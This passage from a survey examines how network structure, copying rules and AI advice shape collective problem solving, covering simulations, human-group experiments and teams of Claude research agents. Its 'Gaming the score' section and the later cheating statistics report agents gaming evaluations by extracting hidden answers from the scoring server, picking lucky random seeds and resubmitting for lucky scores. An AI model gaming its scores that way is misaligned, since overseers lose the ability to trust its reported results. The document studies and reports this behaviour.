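What people copy matters too. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulated 100 firms with 48 decisions each. In one version, a firm that could not improve alone copied the best firm it could see. In another, it chose what suited it from a catalogue of practices shared by several leading firms. Diversity, on the paper's measure, fell by 0.140 in the first version and by 0.060 in the second. The versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the catalogue from that of choosing what suits the firm.

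### When faster communication wins

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) point out in *Copy or collaborate?* that studies contradict each other on which network is best for complex problems. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) traced part of the disagreement to how people copy each other.

The simulations placed groups of 100 agents on ten networks for 200 rounds. One network was complete, with every agent linked to every other. In the other nine, each agent had 19 neighbours, so these networks had the same density and differed only in how their links were arranged. In each round, an agent looked at the solutions of a few randomly chosen contacts, usually three. Depending on the rule being tested, it considered either the best of these solutions or the most common one. It switched only if that solution was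 better than its own. Otherwise, or if there was no most common solution because the contacts' solutions all differed, it searched alone by trying a change to one decision.

On a smooth landscape, every group found the peak, and groups that copied the best solution found it first. On a rugged landscape with 15 decisions, groups that copied the best solution did better in networks where information travels slowly, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while groups that copied the most common solution did better where it travels fast. Barkoczi and Galesic measured speed by a network's diameter, the number of links between its two most distant members. Larger diameters correlated with better results under the first rule (0.83) and worse results under the second (−0.77). Some of the ten networks have the same diameter, so these correlations are based on few distinct values.

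The reversal comes from how easily a new solution spreads under each rule. Suppose a tenth of the group has found a good solution. An agent who looks at three random contacts has a 27% chance of seeing it at least once, which is enough if the agent copies the best solution. The chance of seeing it at least twice, which would make it the most common of the three, is only about 3%. Copying the best spreads solutions so quickly that a slow network helps by giving agents time to explore. Copying the most common already gives them that time, so the greater risk is that a good solution never spreads, and a fast network reduces that risk.

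Groups that copied the most common solution did better in all ten networks. Popular solutions can be bad, but these agents can tell immediately whether a solution is better than their own, so they never adopt a worse one just because it is popular. These groups also did better than agents who only searched alone, so exploration does not fully explain their success.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) gives the general rule that groups do best when either the network or the way people copy favours exploration and the other favours exploitation. However, everyone in a given simulation copies in the same way, while real communities are presumably mixed. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that their result explains a laboratory experiment in which faster networks did better (the next section covers such experiments).

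Dense networks can also perform better when scientists have different standards. In Michelini and Osorio's model, scientists disagreed about the value of some contributions, so an approach one scientist rejected might be excellent for another. If everyone shared everything they tried, diverse communities did best in a complete network. In a cycle, a scientist who had no use for an approach did not adopt it or pass it on, so it might never reach the person who would have valued it. When scientists disagreed about enough contributions (about 30% in the main example), well-connected diverse communities outperformed even like-minded communities in a cycle.

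But Michelini and Osorio measured success by how well each scientist's approach met that scientist's own standards, and the scientists did not have to agree. This measure suits climate modelling, where researchers build different models for different purposes. It is less relevant to a field that has to settle on one method.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Fazelpour and colleagues used an NK landscape to study what happens when scientists take advice from AI. Each community has 100 members, which can represent research teams, and each member's approach consists of 20 decisions. The AI can advise on ten "computational" decisions, such as how to analyse data or predict a molecule's properties. The other ten include how to design animal studies and whether patients will take a drug. Each member can explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 on its own.

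In each round, a team has a 10% or 20% chance of consulting its neighbours, and it copies their best approach if that beats its own. In rounds when it doesn't consult them, it either changes one decision itself or asks the AI. Each of these actions takes the whole round, even if the team gains nothing from it.

The first kind of AI recommends that every team adopt the computational half of the community's current best approach, and a team accepts if that improves its own approach. This AI works much like a hub because it connects every team to the current leader, but it shares only that half of the leader's approach.

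Whether half an approach is useful to other teams depends on how separate the two halves are. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this separation by *modularity*, the share of dependencies that stay within the same half. When K is 9, each decision depends on itself and nine others, so a modularity of 0.8 means that eight of these ten dependencies are in its own half.

At a modularity of 0.8 or more, communities that used the AI a little or moderately ended up with better approaches than communities without it. At 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Across all settings, the AI reduced diversity by 25% on average. (They counted the decisions on which two teams differed, averaged over all pairs, and added this up over the whole run.)

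In highly modular problems, moderate use improved the results even though diversity fell substantially, because teams were converging on methods that worked for most of them. Heavier use made them converge too early. In less modular problems, teams also wasted time on advice that did not suit them.

The treatment example illustrates the second problem. Suppose the AI advises only on the form of the drug, and the leading team uses the daily pill at home. A team that has nurses give a monthly pill, with a fitness of 0.43, asks for advice. The AI recommends a pill because the leader uses one. The team already uses a pill, so it gains nothing that round, while switching to an injection would have raised its fitness to 0.90.

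The AI gave every community an early advantage, but whether it lasted also depended on the teams' expertise. Communities whose teams could explore only five decisions kept a small advantage. Where teams could explore fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, because these more capable teams had more to lose by giving up their own search.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two ways to preserve diversity. One AI picked a team at random from the top tenth and recommended that team's computational choices. This helped only when the problem was highly modular, because varied advice can still be unsuitable. The other AI recommended the one computational change that would most improve the approach of the team that asked. This personalized advice helped over a much wider range of problems, including some where uniform advice did harm. When teams used it lightly, it preserved diversity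 or slightly increased it.

When the two halves were completely separate, personalized advice could leave a team stuck on a poor local peak. With K at 9, each computational decision then depends on the other nine, so that half of the problem has about 93 local peaks, and always making the best single change leads a team to a nearby one. In the treatment example, the best single change for a team giving daily injections at home is to go back to the pill. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better, as did communities whose teams concentrated their own exploration on decisions outside the AI's scope.

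The personalized AI is very idealized, however. It has complete information about each team's approach and the exact effect of every change. Teams also recognize bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it. Real researchers may ask for help because they can't judge the matter themselves, and might follow bad advice for years. The case against giving everyone the same advice therefore looks stronger than the case for personalized advice, at least for problems whose parts depend heavily on each other.

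### Getting stuck without bad luck

As in bandit models, diversity helps mainly with hard problems, and researchers can agree too early because they all prefer what looks best at the time. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions, including sparse networks, individual inertia and errors in communication, work by increasing transient diversity.

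But lock-in has a different cause in these landscape models. In Zollman's models, a community abandons the better arm because its results were misleading, and larger batches make this less likely. Here, agents know the exact fitness of everything they try, and they get stuck because they have all copied an approach that no single change can improve. Testing the daily pill on another 10,000 patients would not help them, since it would only confirm that the pill scores 0.50.

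Adding people also helps less than in bandit models. A large bandit community nearly always includes someone confident enough to keep testing the better arm. But if a hundred teams have all copied the daily pill, they all have the same three changes to try, and all three fail. At least one team has to work from a different starting point long enough to find something better than the pill.

Such a mistake may also be harder to notice in the landscape models, because the best approach may be a combination that nobody has tried and that therefore has no record. In a bandit model, a community that has abandoned an arm can still look up how few times it was tried.

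## Experiments with human groups

Simulated agents copy each other by a rule the modeller chose, but people decide for themselves whom to copy and when, so researchers have also tested networks with volunteers. The researchers give each group a problem, control who can see whose work, and compare how well differently connected groups do.

Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt ran the earliest of these experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1950, with groups of five. As Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) explain in *Facts and Figuring*, star networks did better than complete networks at tasks that involved combining scattered information. The person at the centre of a star was almost certain to receive everything and could then pass it on. Members could use only one link at a time, so people in the complete network had to work out whom to tell first. Later experimenters found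 that centralized groups also did better on difficult problems, once somebody began coordinating the work.

These tasks needed little exploration, because one person with all the information could work out the answer. Centralization may also help with exploration, but *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports a benefit only when links run both ways. The benefit doesn't appear when people at the edge follow a core that doesn't follow them back, as in many online networks.

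### An experiment that surveys describe differently

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and gave them a score for each guess. Neighbours in the network could see each other's guesses and scores. Groups tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different number would have scored just as well. Networks with local cliques did better when the problem called for broad exploration, and networks with more long-distance links did better when it called for less.

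*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a two-dimensional map with several peaks for the most rewarding position. Every player had three neighbours, so the eight networks tested differed only in how the links were arranged. In *efficient* networks, information could travel between any two players in a few steps. These networks did "unambiguously better" (Mason and Watts, quoted by Akçakır and colleagues), even though earlier theory suggested that a map like this should favour networks that spread information slowly.

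Zollman's 2025 survey nevertheless lists this study among those in which limiting information can improve a group's performance. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, call its findings inconclusive. Neither description fits the main result. The study does support part of Zollman's view, since the groups that explored more did better in the long run, as Shore and colleagues point out. Surprisingly, though, the efficient networks explored more than the less efficient ones.

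Shore and colleagues explain this by clustering. If a player's three neighbours all see each other, they often end up in the same part of the map, which looks like a consensus worth joining. In an efficient network, the three neighbours are more likely to be in different places, so the player sees just as many results, but more varied ones.

The map also made mistakes easy to escape. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, note that players could move from any position to any other in one step, so a group on a low peak could find a higher one with one lucky jump. By contrast, the agents in Lazer and Friedman's model, which did better in networks that spread information slowly, changed only one decision at a time.

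Differences in how people use what they see could also explain the conflict. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations produced either result, depending on whether agents copied the best solution or the most common one. Simulations by Akçakır and colleagues also produced either result, depending on whether agents copied each other or collaborated. But free movement is probably an important part of the explanation, because two later experiments restricted it and sparser networks performed better in both. Those experiments also compared a complete network with a sparser one, which Mason and Watts did not do, so restricting movement may not be the only reason for the different result.

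### Improving one step at a time

For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians for eight contests. In each contest, two groups competed to build the best statistical model for the same data by choosing which variables to include. Seven contests used groups of ten, and one used groups of twenty. One contest had 14 candidate variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models.

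In each contest, one group was a complete network, and in the other each person saw only four neighbours. To keep the amount of information equal, the software showed members of the complete network only the four best solutions in their group. In each of 15 rounds, people could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's model. If a change made a model worse, the software restored the old one.

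The sparse group found the better model in all eight contests, and its model was 20% better on average. If the networks made no difference, one kind of network would win all eight only about once in 128 times. The sparse groups found the best possible model in four contests, and the groups with complete networks never did.

In the complete networks, 64% of members immediately copied the best model available, so after the first round their average model was 69% better than that of the sparse networks. People in both kinds of network explored equally often, but those in the complete networks mostly explored from the same starting point, while those in the sparse networks were spread out and tried 36% more distinct models. But by the end, 84% of people in the sparse networks had a better model than anyone in the competing complete network.

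Each person in a sparse group of ten still saw four of the other nine, so a modest cut in communication was enough. The experiment is good evidence that people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's agents when they have to follow the same rules. It is weaker evidence of how often real work has such rules. A data scientist at work can change five variables at once, or put up with a worse model for a week while developing a new idea. Brackbill and Centola had in mind fields where people face strong pressure to show continual improvement.

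### Combining separate discoveries

Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to design a remedy for a virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the subjects were 144 students in Montpellier, which makes 24 groups. Each person combined ingredients three at a time and saw how well each mixture worked. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened a separate line of discovery with three stages, A1 to A3 or B1 to B3. A group needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

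In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all five colleagues' remedies after each of 72 trials. The partly connected groups were made up of three pairs. People saw only their partner's remedies at first, but from the 36th trial someone occasionally visited another pair.

Seven of the twelve partly connected groups discovered both A3 and B3, and all seven then combined them, whereas none of the twelve fully connected groups discovered both. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they stopped improving after 35 trials. Their members had quickly adopted whichever line succeeded first, and starting the other line would have meant accepting lower scores for a while.

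Five of the partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all three pairs followed the same line, so they had nothing to combine. That is about what one would expect if each pair chose its line by tossing a coin, since all three would then agree one time in four (2 × (1/2)³). In the other two groups, the pairs began on different lines, but after making contact everyone moved to the one that was scoring better. Separation made it likely that a group would develop both lines but didn't guarantee it, and contact could still end one line too early. A manager who knew that there were two lines could assign people to each.

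The task's design favored separation, because the best remedies required combining both lines. Rival scientific theories often can't be combined this way. Derex and Boyd also warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory innovate more slowly and are more likely to lose existing skills, so an intermediate level of contact is probably best.

### Finding facts and interpreting them

In the experiments since 2008 described so far, people immediately saw a score for their solution. Shore and colleagues used a task in which nobody knew for certain whether they were right. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. There were between 69 and 83 clues, some useless or misleading. People could search for clues by keyword once a minute, pass them to neighbours, and look at their neighbours'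 current answers. Each person earned up to 60 cents for every minute in which their recorded answers were correct.

Shore and colleagues analysed 51 runs with 352 people and four networks:

- The *caveman* network had four tight groups of four, with a few links between them.
- The *hierarchy* also had four tight groups, but in a centralized arrangement.
- The *rewired caveman* replaced some of the links inside the groups with long-distance ones.
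- The *ring* was a cycle of 16.

People had about three and a half neighbours on average in every network except the ring, where they had two. The caveman and rewired caveman networks therefore differ mainly in clustering, though the rewired one is also somewhat more centralized.

Clustering helped people find facts with less duplication. In the caveman network, people found each clue about 4.0 times, compared with 4.8 times in the ring. They did this without searching more, because they knew what their neighbours had already found and looked for something else. Clustering also made their interpretations more alike. Caveman groups recorded about 35 different theories, compared with about 41 in the rewired and ring groups. Among people who copied an answer, those in clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong one.

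On balance, the clustered groups did better. A caveman group earned about $3.92 a minute in total, a rewired group about 9% less and a ring about 17% less. These figures, like those for clues and theories, are estimates for a group's first attempt at one of the three puzzles. The hierarchy fell between the caveman and the rewired caveman, but its results were not clearly different from either. The less clustered groups' extra theories did not make up for their wasted searches, perhaps because a group that settled on a wrong theory could still come across a clue that contradicted it, whereas in a bandit problem it would have stopped receiving such evidence.

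Shore and colleagues suggest that people gathering information should share it freely with close colleagues but keep their working theories to themselves. This advice fits the simulations in which sharing data helped and sharing opinions hurt. Their experiment didn't test the advice, because clues and answers travelled over the same links in every group.

### Taking breaks from each other

A group can also limit contact by restricting when its members see each other's work. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling-salesperson problem of finding the shortest round trip through the 25 cities on each map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Members saw each other's latest routes in every round in some groups, in every third round in others, and never in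 the rest.

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Distinct routes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with intermittent contact found routes about as good on average as groups with constant contact, without the same loss of exploration, and both did better than groups with no contact. Groups with intermittent contact also found the shortest route most often. Their lead over groups with no contact could easily be chance, but their lead over groups with constant contact was statistically significant once Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for differences in ability and between maps.

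By a rough calculation, groups of three in constant contact found the shortest route about as often as two people working separately would have. At least one of three people working separately found it 44.1% of the time. If each was equally likely to find it, each had about an 18% chance, and at least one of two such people would find it about 32% of the time.

People in constant contact often came close to the shortest route but rarely improved from there. In 18.5% of rounds, they had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and no one in their group had found the shortest route, but they improved on only 2.9% of those occasions. People in intermittent contact were that close in only 10.6% of rounds, but improved on 8.9% of those occasions. Even the person with the best route benefited from seeing the others' routes after a break, because a worse route could contain a good section that the best one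 lacked.

The advantage disappeared in a second set of trials, in which people could reload their own best route with one click. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route about equally often, between 38% and 39% of the time. The button made people stay close to what they already had, and they tried between 20% and 29% fewer distinct routes. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that software should sometimes hide people's own earlier work as well as their colleagues'. But research teams keep records of their best results, for good reason, so the trials with the button are more relevant to them.

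### Sharing judgements

Other experiments have studied what happens when people exchange opinions. *The kind of group you want to belong to* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) compared a complete network with a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long-distance. Zollman reports that in one of its experiments the small-world groups made smaller errors, individually and collectively. The opinion-averaging model predicts that the complete network will be among the best.

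Individual and collective errors can move in opposite directions because of a simple identity:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − spread of their opinions

The spread is the average squared distance between each opinion and the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their individual squared errors average 650 and the spread is 625, so the squared error of their average guess, 105, is 650 − 625 = 25. After talking, they guess 115 and 125. Both are now closer to the truth, but their average is 120, and its squared error is 425 − 25 = 400. The group's estimate got worse because the spread fell by 600 while the average individual squared error fell by only 225. The small-world groups avoided this trade-off, since they did better on both measures.

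Zollman's survey describes two experiments in which many people adopted the majority view among their neighbours, especially when they knew little about the network. It also covers experiments where people each receive a private clue and then announce their guesses in turn. Groups fail to use much of their information because later members follow earlier announcements instead of revealing their own clues. Some subjects trust their own clue anyway, which gives everyone after them new information.

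### People facing bandit problems

None of the network comparisons above used a bandit problem, so they don't directly test whether a complete network makes people abandon a better option after bad luck. Researchers have given bandit problems to groups, but mostly to compare groups with individuals. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas* (2014), 54 people played alone and 140 played in groups of five. Over 100 rounds, the group members averaged 397 points out of a possible 600, and the individuals averaged 322.

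*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) is more relevant to lock-in. In a simulation, a modest tendency to follow others led agents to sample risky but better-paying options more often and make better choices, and people in online experiments behaved as the model predicted. Social influence can therefore correct for bad luck as well as spread its effects, as long as someone is still using the better option.

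However, a group needs more than contact between its members to be intelligent. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (2026), people searched a three-dimensional virtual environment for moving resources. Groups benefited when their members selectively used information about who was doing well, and the benefit depended on how quickly the environment changed.

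### What kind of task favours what kind of network

| Type of task | Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting scattered information | Bavelas and Leavitt | Star and complete networks of 5 | The star did better |
| Guessing a high-scoring number | Mason and colleagues | Several networks | The best network depended on the problem |
| Searching a map with free movement | Mason and Watts | Eight networks of 16, in 256 experiments | Efficient networks did better |
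| Improving a model step by step | Brackbill and Centola | Complete and sparse networks of 10 or 20, in 8 pairs | The sparse network won all 8 |
| Combining two lines of discovery | Derex and Boyd | Full and partial connection, 24 groups of 6 | Both lines completed by 0 of 12 and 7 of 12 groups |
| Finding and interpreting clues | Shore and colleagues | Four networks of 16, in 51 runs | Clustered groups had fewer theories but earned more |
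| Finding the shortest route | Bernstein and colleagues | Constant, intermittent and no contact, groups of 3 | Shortest route found by 33%, 48% and 44% |
| Judging without new evidence | Jönsson and colleagues | Complete and small-world networks | The small world was more accurate in one experiment |

Less contact helped most when a group could easily settle on a decent solution and found it hard to abandon. More contact helped when people had to gather facts or could move freely between solutions. Jonard and colleagues describe the evidence for the benefits of sparse networks as mixed. That is fair if all the tasks are considered together, but the differences between tasks roughly match the predictions of the landscape models.

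Diversity alone was not enough for good results. The groups with no contact tried the most routes, but their routes were the worst on average. Groups in the ring network produced more theories than those in the caveman network but earned less. In the virus task, the partly connected groups needed a period apart to develop different lines and then contact to combine them. These results support transient diversity more than permanently sparse networks.

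### From strangers in a laboratory to research teams

These experiments can show that a network caused a difference, because the experimenters assigned people to networks at random. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real laboratory, or even which direction it would go. A researcher behind the experiment on intermittent contact called its task "very stylized" in Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*.

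Copying was much easier in the experiments than it is in research. A subject could adopt a better solution with a click or two, while a research team might need months to learn another team's methods. That delay preserves some diversity even when everyone reads everyone else's results, so a well-connected field may converge more slowly than the experiments suggest. Communication also took almost no effort. In the clue-finding task, people who shared a clue sent it to all their neighbours 93% of the time on average, and Shore and colleagues say it is unclear what would happen if communication were slower or took more effort.

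The way subjects were paid probably exaggerated convergence too. Experimenters often paid people according to how good their solutions were in each round or minute, so exploring could reduce their pay. Scientists can earn credit for pursuing an unpopular idea for years. But they also have bosses, friends and reputations, which can make it harder to disagree, whereas the subjects were mostly anonymous strangers with nothing to lose by ignoring each other.

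In most of the search tasks, people learned the exact quality of a solution as soon as they tried it, so a bad score was never just bad luck. Research teams can get misleading results and may wait years to find out that they made a mistake. This could make research communities more vulnerable than the experimental groups to settling on the wrong theory.

The best network density also depends on group size. Jonard and colleagues simulated communities of 3 to 96 researchers choosing between two options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time. After 2,000 rounds, sparser networks were more accurate in communities of up to eight, about the size of many experimental groups. In communities of twelve or more, the best density was about 35%, because good results took too long to spread in sparser networks. After 10,000 rounds, the best density was closer to 20%. An organization with hundreds of researchers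 could therefore cut far too many links if it copied the sparsest network from a small experiment.

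## Experiments with teams of AI research agents

Teams of AI agents can now work for days on real research problems, whereas volunteers in a laboratory solve short puzzles. An agent here is a language model that runs programs and acts on the results without waiting for a person. Experimenters can log every idea such a team tries and restart the team under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human research group. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two such experiments in 2026, both on AI alignment.

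### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model, or student, had about eight times as many parameters as its teacher and had to learn which of two chat replies was better.

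Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models. It could post findings to a shared forum, upload code for the others to use, and send its student's predictions to a server that returned a score. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

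Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

### Different starting points

Those nine agents each began with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for reading a model's internal activity or giving some training data more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without separate directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

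To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. The entropy H is zero if all nine agents work on the same family and 3.17 bits if they work on nine different ones. Raising 2 to the power H gives roughly the number of families in real use. If six agents chose self-training and the other three each chose a different family of their own, H would be 1.45 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 equally popular families.

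Entropy collapsed quickly among the agents without separate directions, as they concentrated on a few families of methods such as self-training. It stayed higher among the agents with different directions, which also improved faster and finished with a higher score.

This looks like transient diversity, but the comparison involves only one team of each kind. Agents in a team read each other's findings, so nine agents aren't nine independent trials. The directions also supplied ideas, not only variety. One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used the student's internal activity, as the directions had hinted, so the hint itself may have helped.

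The agents stayed diverse without sharing less. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried several ways of sharing findings. Copying all of them into every agent's workspace worked best, because an agent could come across results it would not have known to search for. This arrangement is close to a complete network, and its success fits the view of Rosenstock and colleagues that a community should protect diversity without giving up data.

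Vague directions also worked better than detailed ones during development. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many concerned self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed. Agents with only a vague direction could change course after poor early results.

Wen and colleagues also describe how an agent can avoid abandoning an approach too early. An automatic search that ranks ideas only by their scores might drop a whole approach after one bad result, but an agent that reads the training logs may find that a badly chosen setting ruined the run, fix it and try again. The researchers in Zollman's model can't do this because they see only successes and failures.

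### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

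None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected, but giving agents different starting points can't fix the weakness, because they all relied on the same scoring server. A flaw in the server would be an error they all shared, whether or not such a score measures alignment.

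The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline for coding. The second best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a method with an original PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. Agents that explore different directions can therefore still all depend on the same quirk of the data.

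### Directions from experienced researchers

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), seems at first to contradict the finding about starting points. It gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each problem, the agents repeatedly trained a small model and tested it on three to five benchmarks. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

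The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

This comparison doesn't conflict with the April result, which came from an experiment on whether agents do better with different starting points. Here, all five agents in a guided team received the same idea, so the comparison tested whether experts choose better starting points than the agents do.

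Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran a smaller experiment that did test the effect of varied ideas. In it, 21 teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one human idea that all their agents shared, and seven received a different human idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas did no better than the others. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

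The variety may not have lasted long enough to help. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families of methods, while teams with one shared idea began with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family.

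The agents were allowed to abandon their assigned idea after a fair trial, and a shared leaderboard showed them which methods were winning. They also all had the same survey of published methods, which may have given them a good default. The problem may therefore have been easy enough that diversity had little to offer. This study also used a newer model than the April study and detailed ideas instead of vague hints, so several explanations remain possible. But it found no clear benefit across 21 teams, while the April study found one by comparing only two, so the case for different starting points is weaker than the April result suggests.

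### Did the agents agree too early?

The agents converged. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods they proposed for the sycophancy problem used one published technique. Across the ten problems, breadth of search did not correlate with success. In the work on jailbreaks and on models that conceal their uncertainty, agents switched to a different training method about halfway through, when it began to score better, so they had not become locked into their earlier choice.

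But the agents may have missed better methods. In two further runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without this rule. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without it. In a separate safety audit that the agents had not optimized for, the surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents forced away from the usual methods can therefore find something better, but two runs are too few to show how often.

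Another test removed the forum and leaderboard, so the agents working on sycophancy could not see each other's results. Their best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when they could. Sharing may have helped, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, where it could have drawn other agents towards a method that had not improved.

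This study had more success with a production model. A team of agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agents had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so the 65% probably overstates their success.

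### What copies of one model share

Human colleagues differ in education, habits and ambitions, but copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The copies therefore have the same knowledge and gaps, and tend to rate the same ideas as promising. They differ only in their instructions, the information they have received since they started, and the randomness in how they generate text.

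Sometimes even that randomness makes almost no difference. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated Mason and Watts's map-searching task with groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Across 480 games, 7,677 of the copies' 7,680 first moves were to the exact centre of the map, so all 16 copies in a group almost always searched the same square first.

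Adding one sentence that told the agents to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 100. The eight networks differed by less than 3 points. Groups with random starts did better in networks where information travels quickly, as Mason and Watts's human groups had, but the network made no clear difference for groups without random starts.

The copies also imitated each other more than people did. They chose a position close to a neighbour's previous one in 77% of moves, or 86% after random starts, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the copies were on average two or three squares apart, while the people were about ten apart.

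Zollman's first model suggests that a shared starting belief could make a team more likely to abandon the better arm. Ten people who have random starting beliefs and share everything abandon it at most about 11% of the time on average, because one of them is usually very confident. Ten copies of an AI agent that all start with a belief of 0.66 have no very confident member, so they could abandon it up to 52% of the time, the same limit as for one copy alone. Adding copies can still help a little, because they collect more evidence before anyone reconsiders.

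If identical copies of an agent all start out believing that the better arm is probably worse, none of them ever tries it. With random starting beliefs, ten different people all start with this belief about one time in a thousand, but ten identical copies do so half the time. Removing links between the copies wouldn't help, because none of them has evidence about that arm to share. Telling some of them to test it would help. Real copies are not this uniform on every task, but the calculation suggests why assigned starting points might matter more than the network.

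Agents can also adopt each other's methods faster than human research teams can. Anthropic's agents could download each other's code and build on it, so there was little delay that could preserve diversity.

### Who sees whose ideas

Adding agents to a group may bring in few new ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals by groups of agents and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas. Groups of three produced about 1.03 distinct ideas per agent and groups of seven produced 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

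How the agents worked together made a larger difference. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 on the same measure of diversity, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Having agents write down ideas before seeing anyone else's increased diversity at the start, and dividing them into subgroups kept criticism going later. But nobody carried out the proposals, and an AI judge gave the less diverse expert groups higher marks for quality (8.50 out of 10 against 7.88), so the study can't show that the extra variety led to better research.

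*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with an objective measure of success. Teams of five agents, all copies of a small Qwen model, tried to find formulas that fitted scientific data. Each team had 50 model calls per problem, spread over ten rounds. The table compares ways of arranging the teams on 100 problems, with a computer choosing from all of a team's proposals the formula that best fitted the training data. Error is measured on new data and averaged using the geometric mean.

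| Arrangement | Typical number of distinct formulas | Average error compared with independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.5 | — |
| Ring | 2 | About 2.1 times as large |
| Star | 5 | No clear difference |
| Complete network | 7 | No clear difference |

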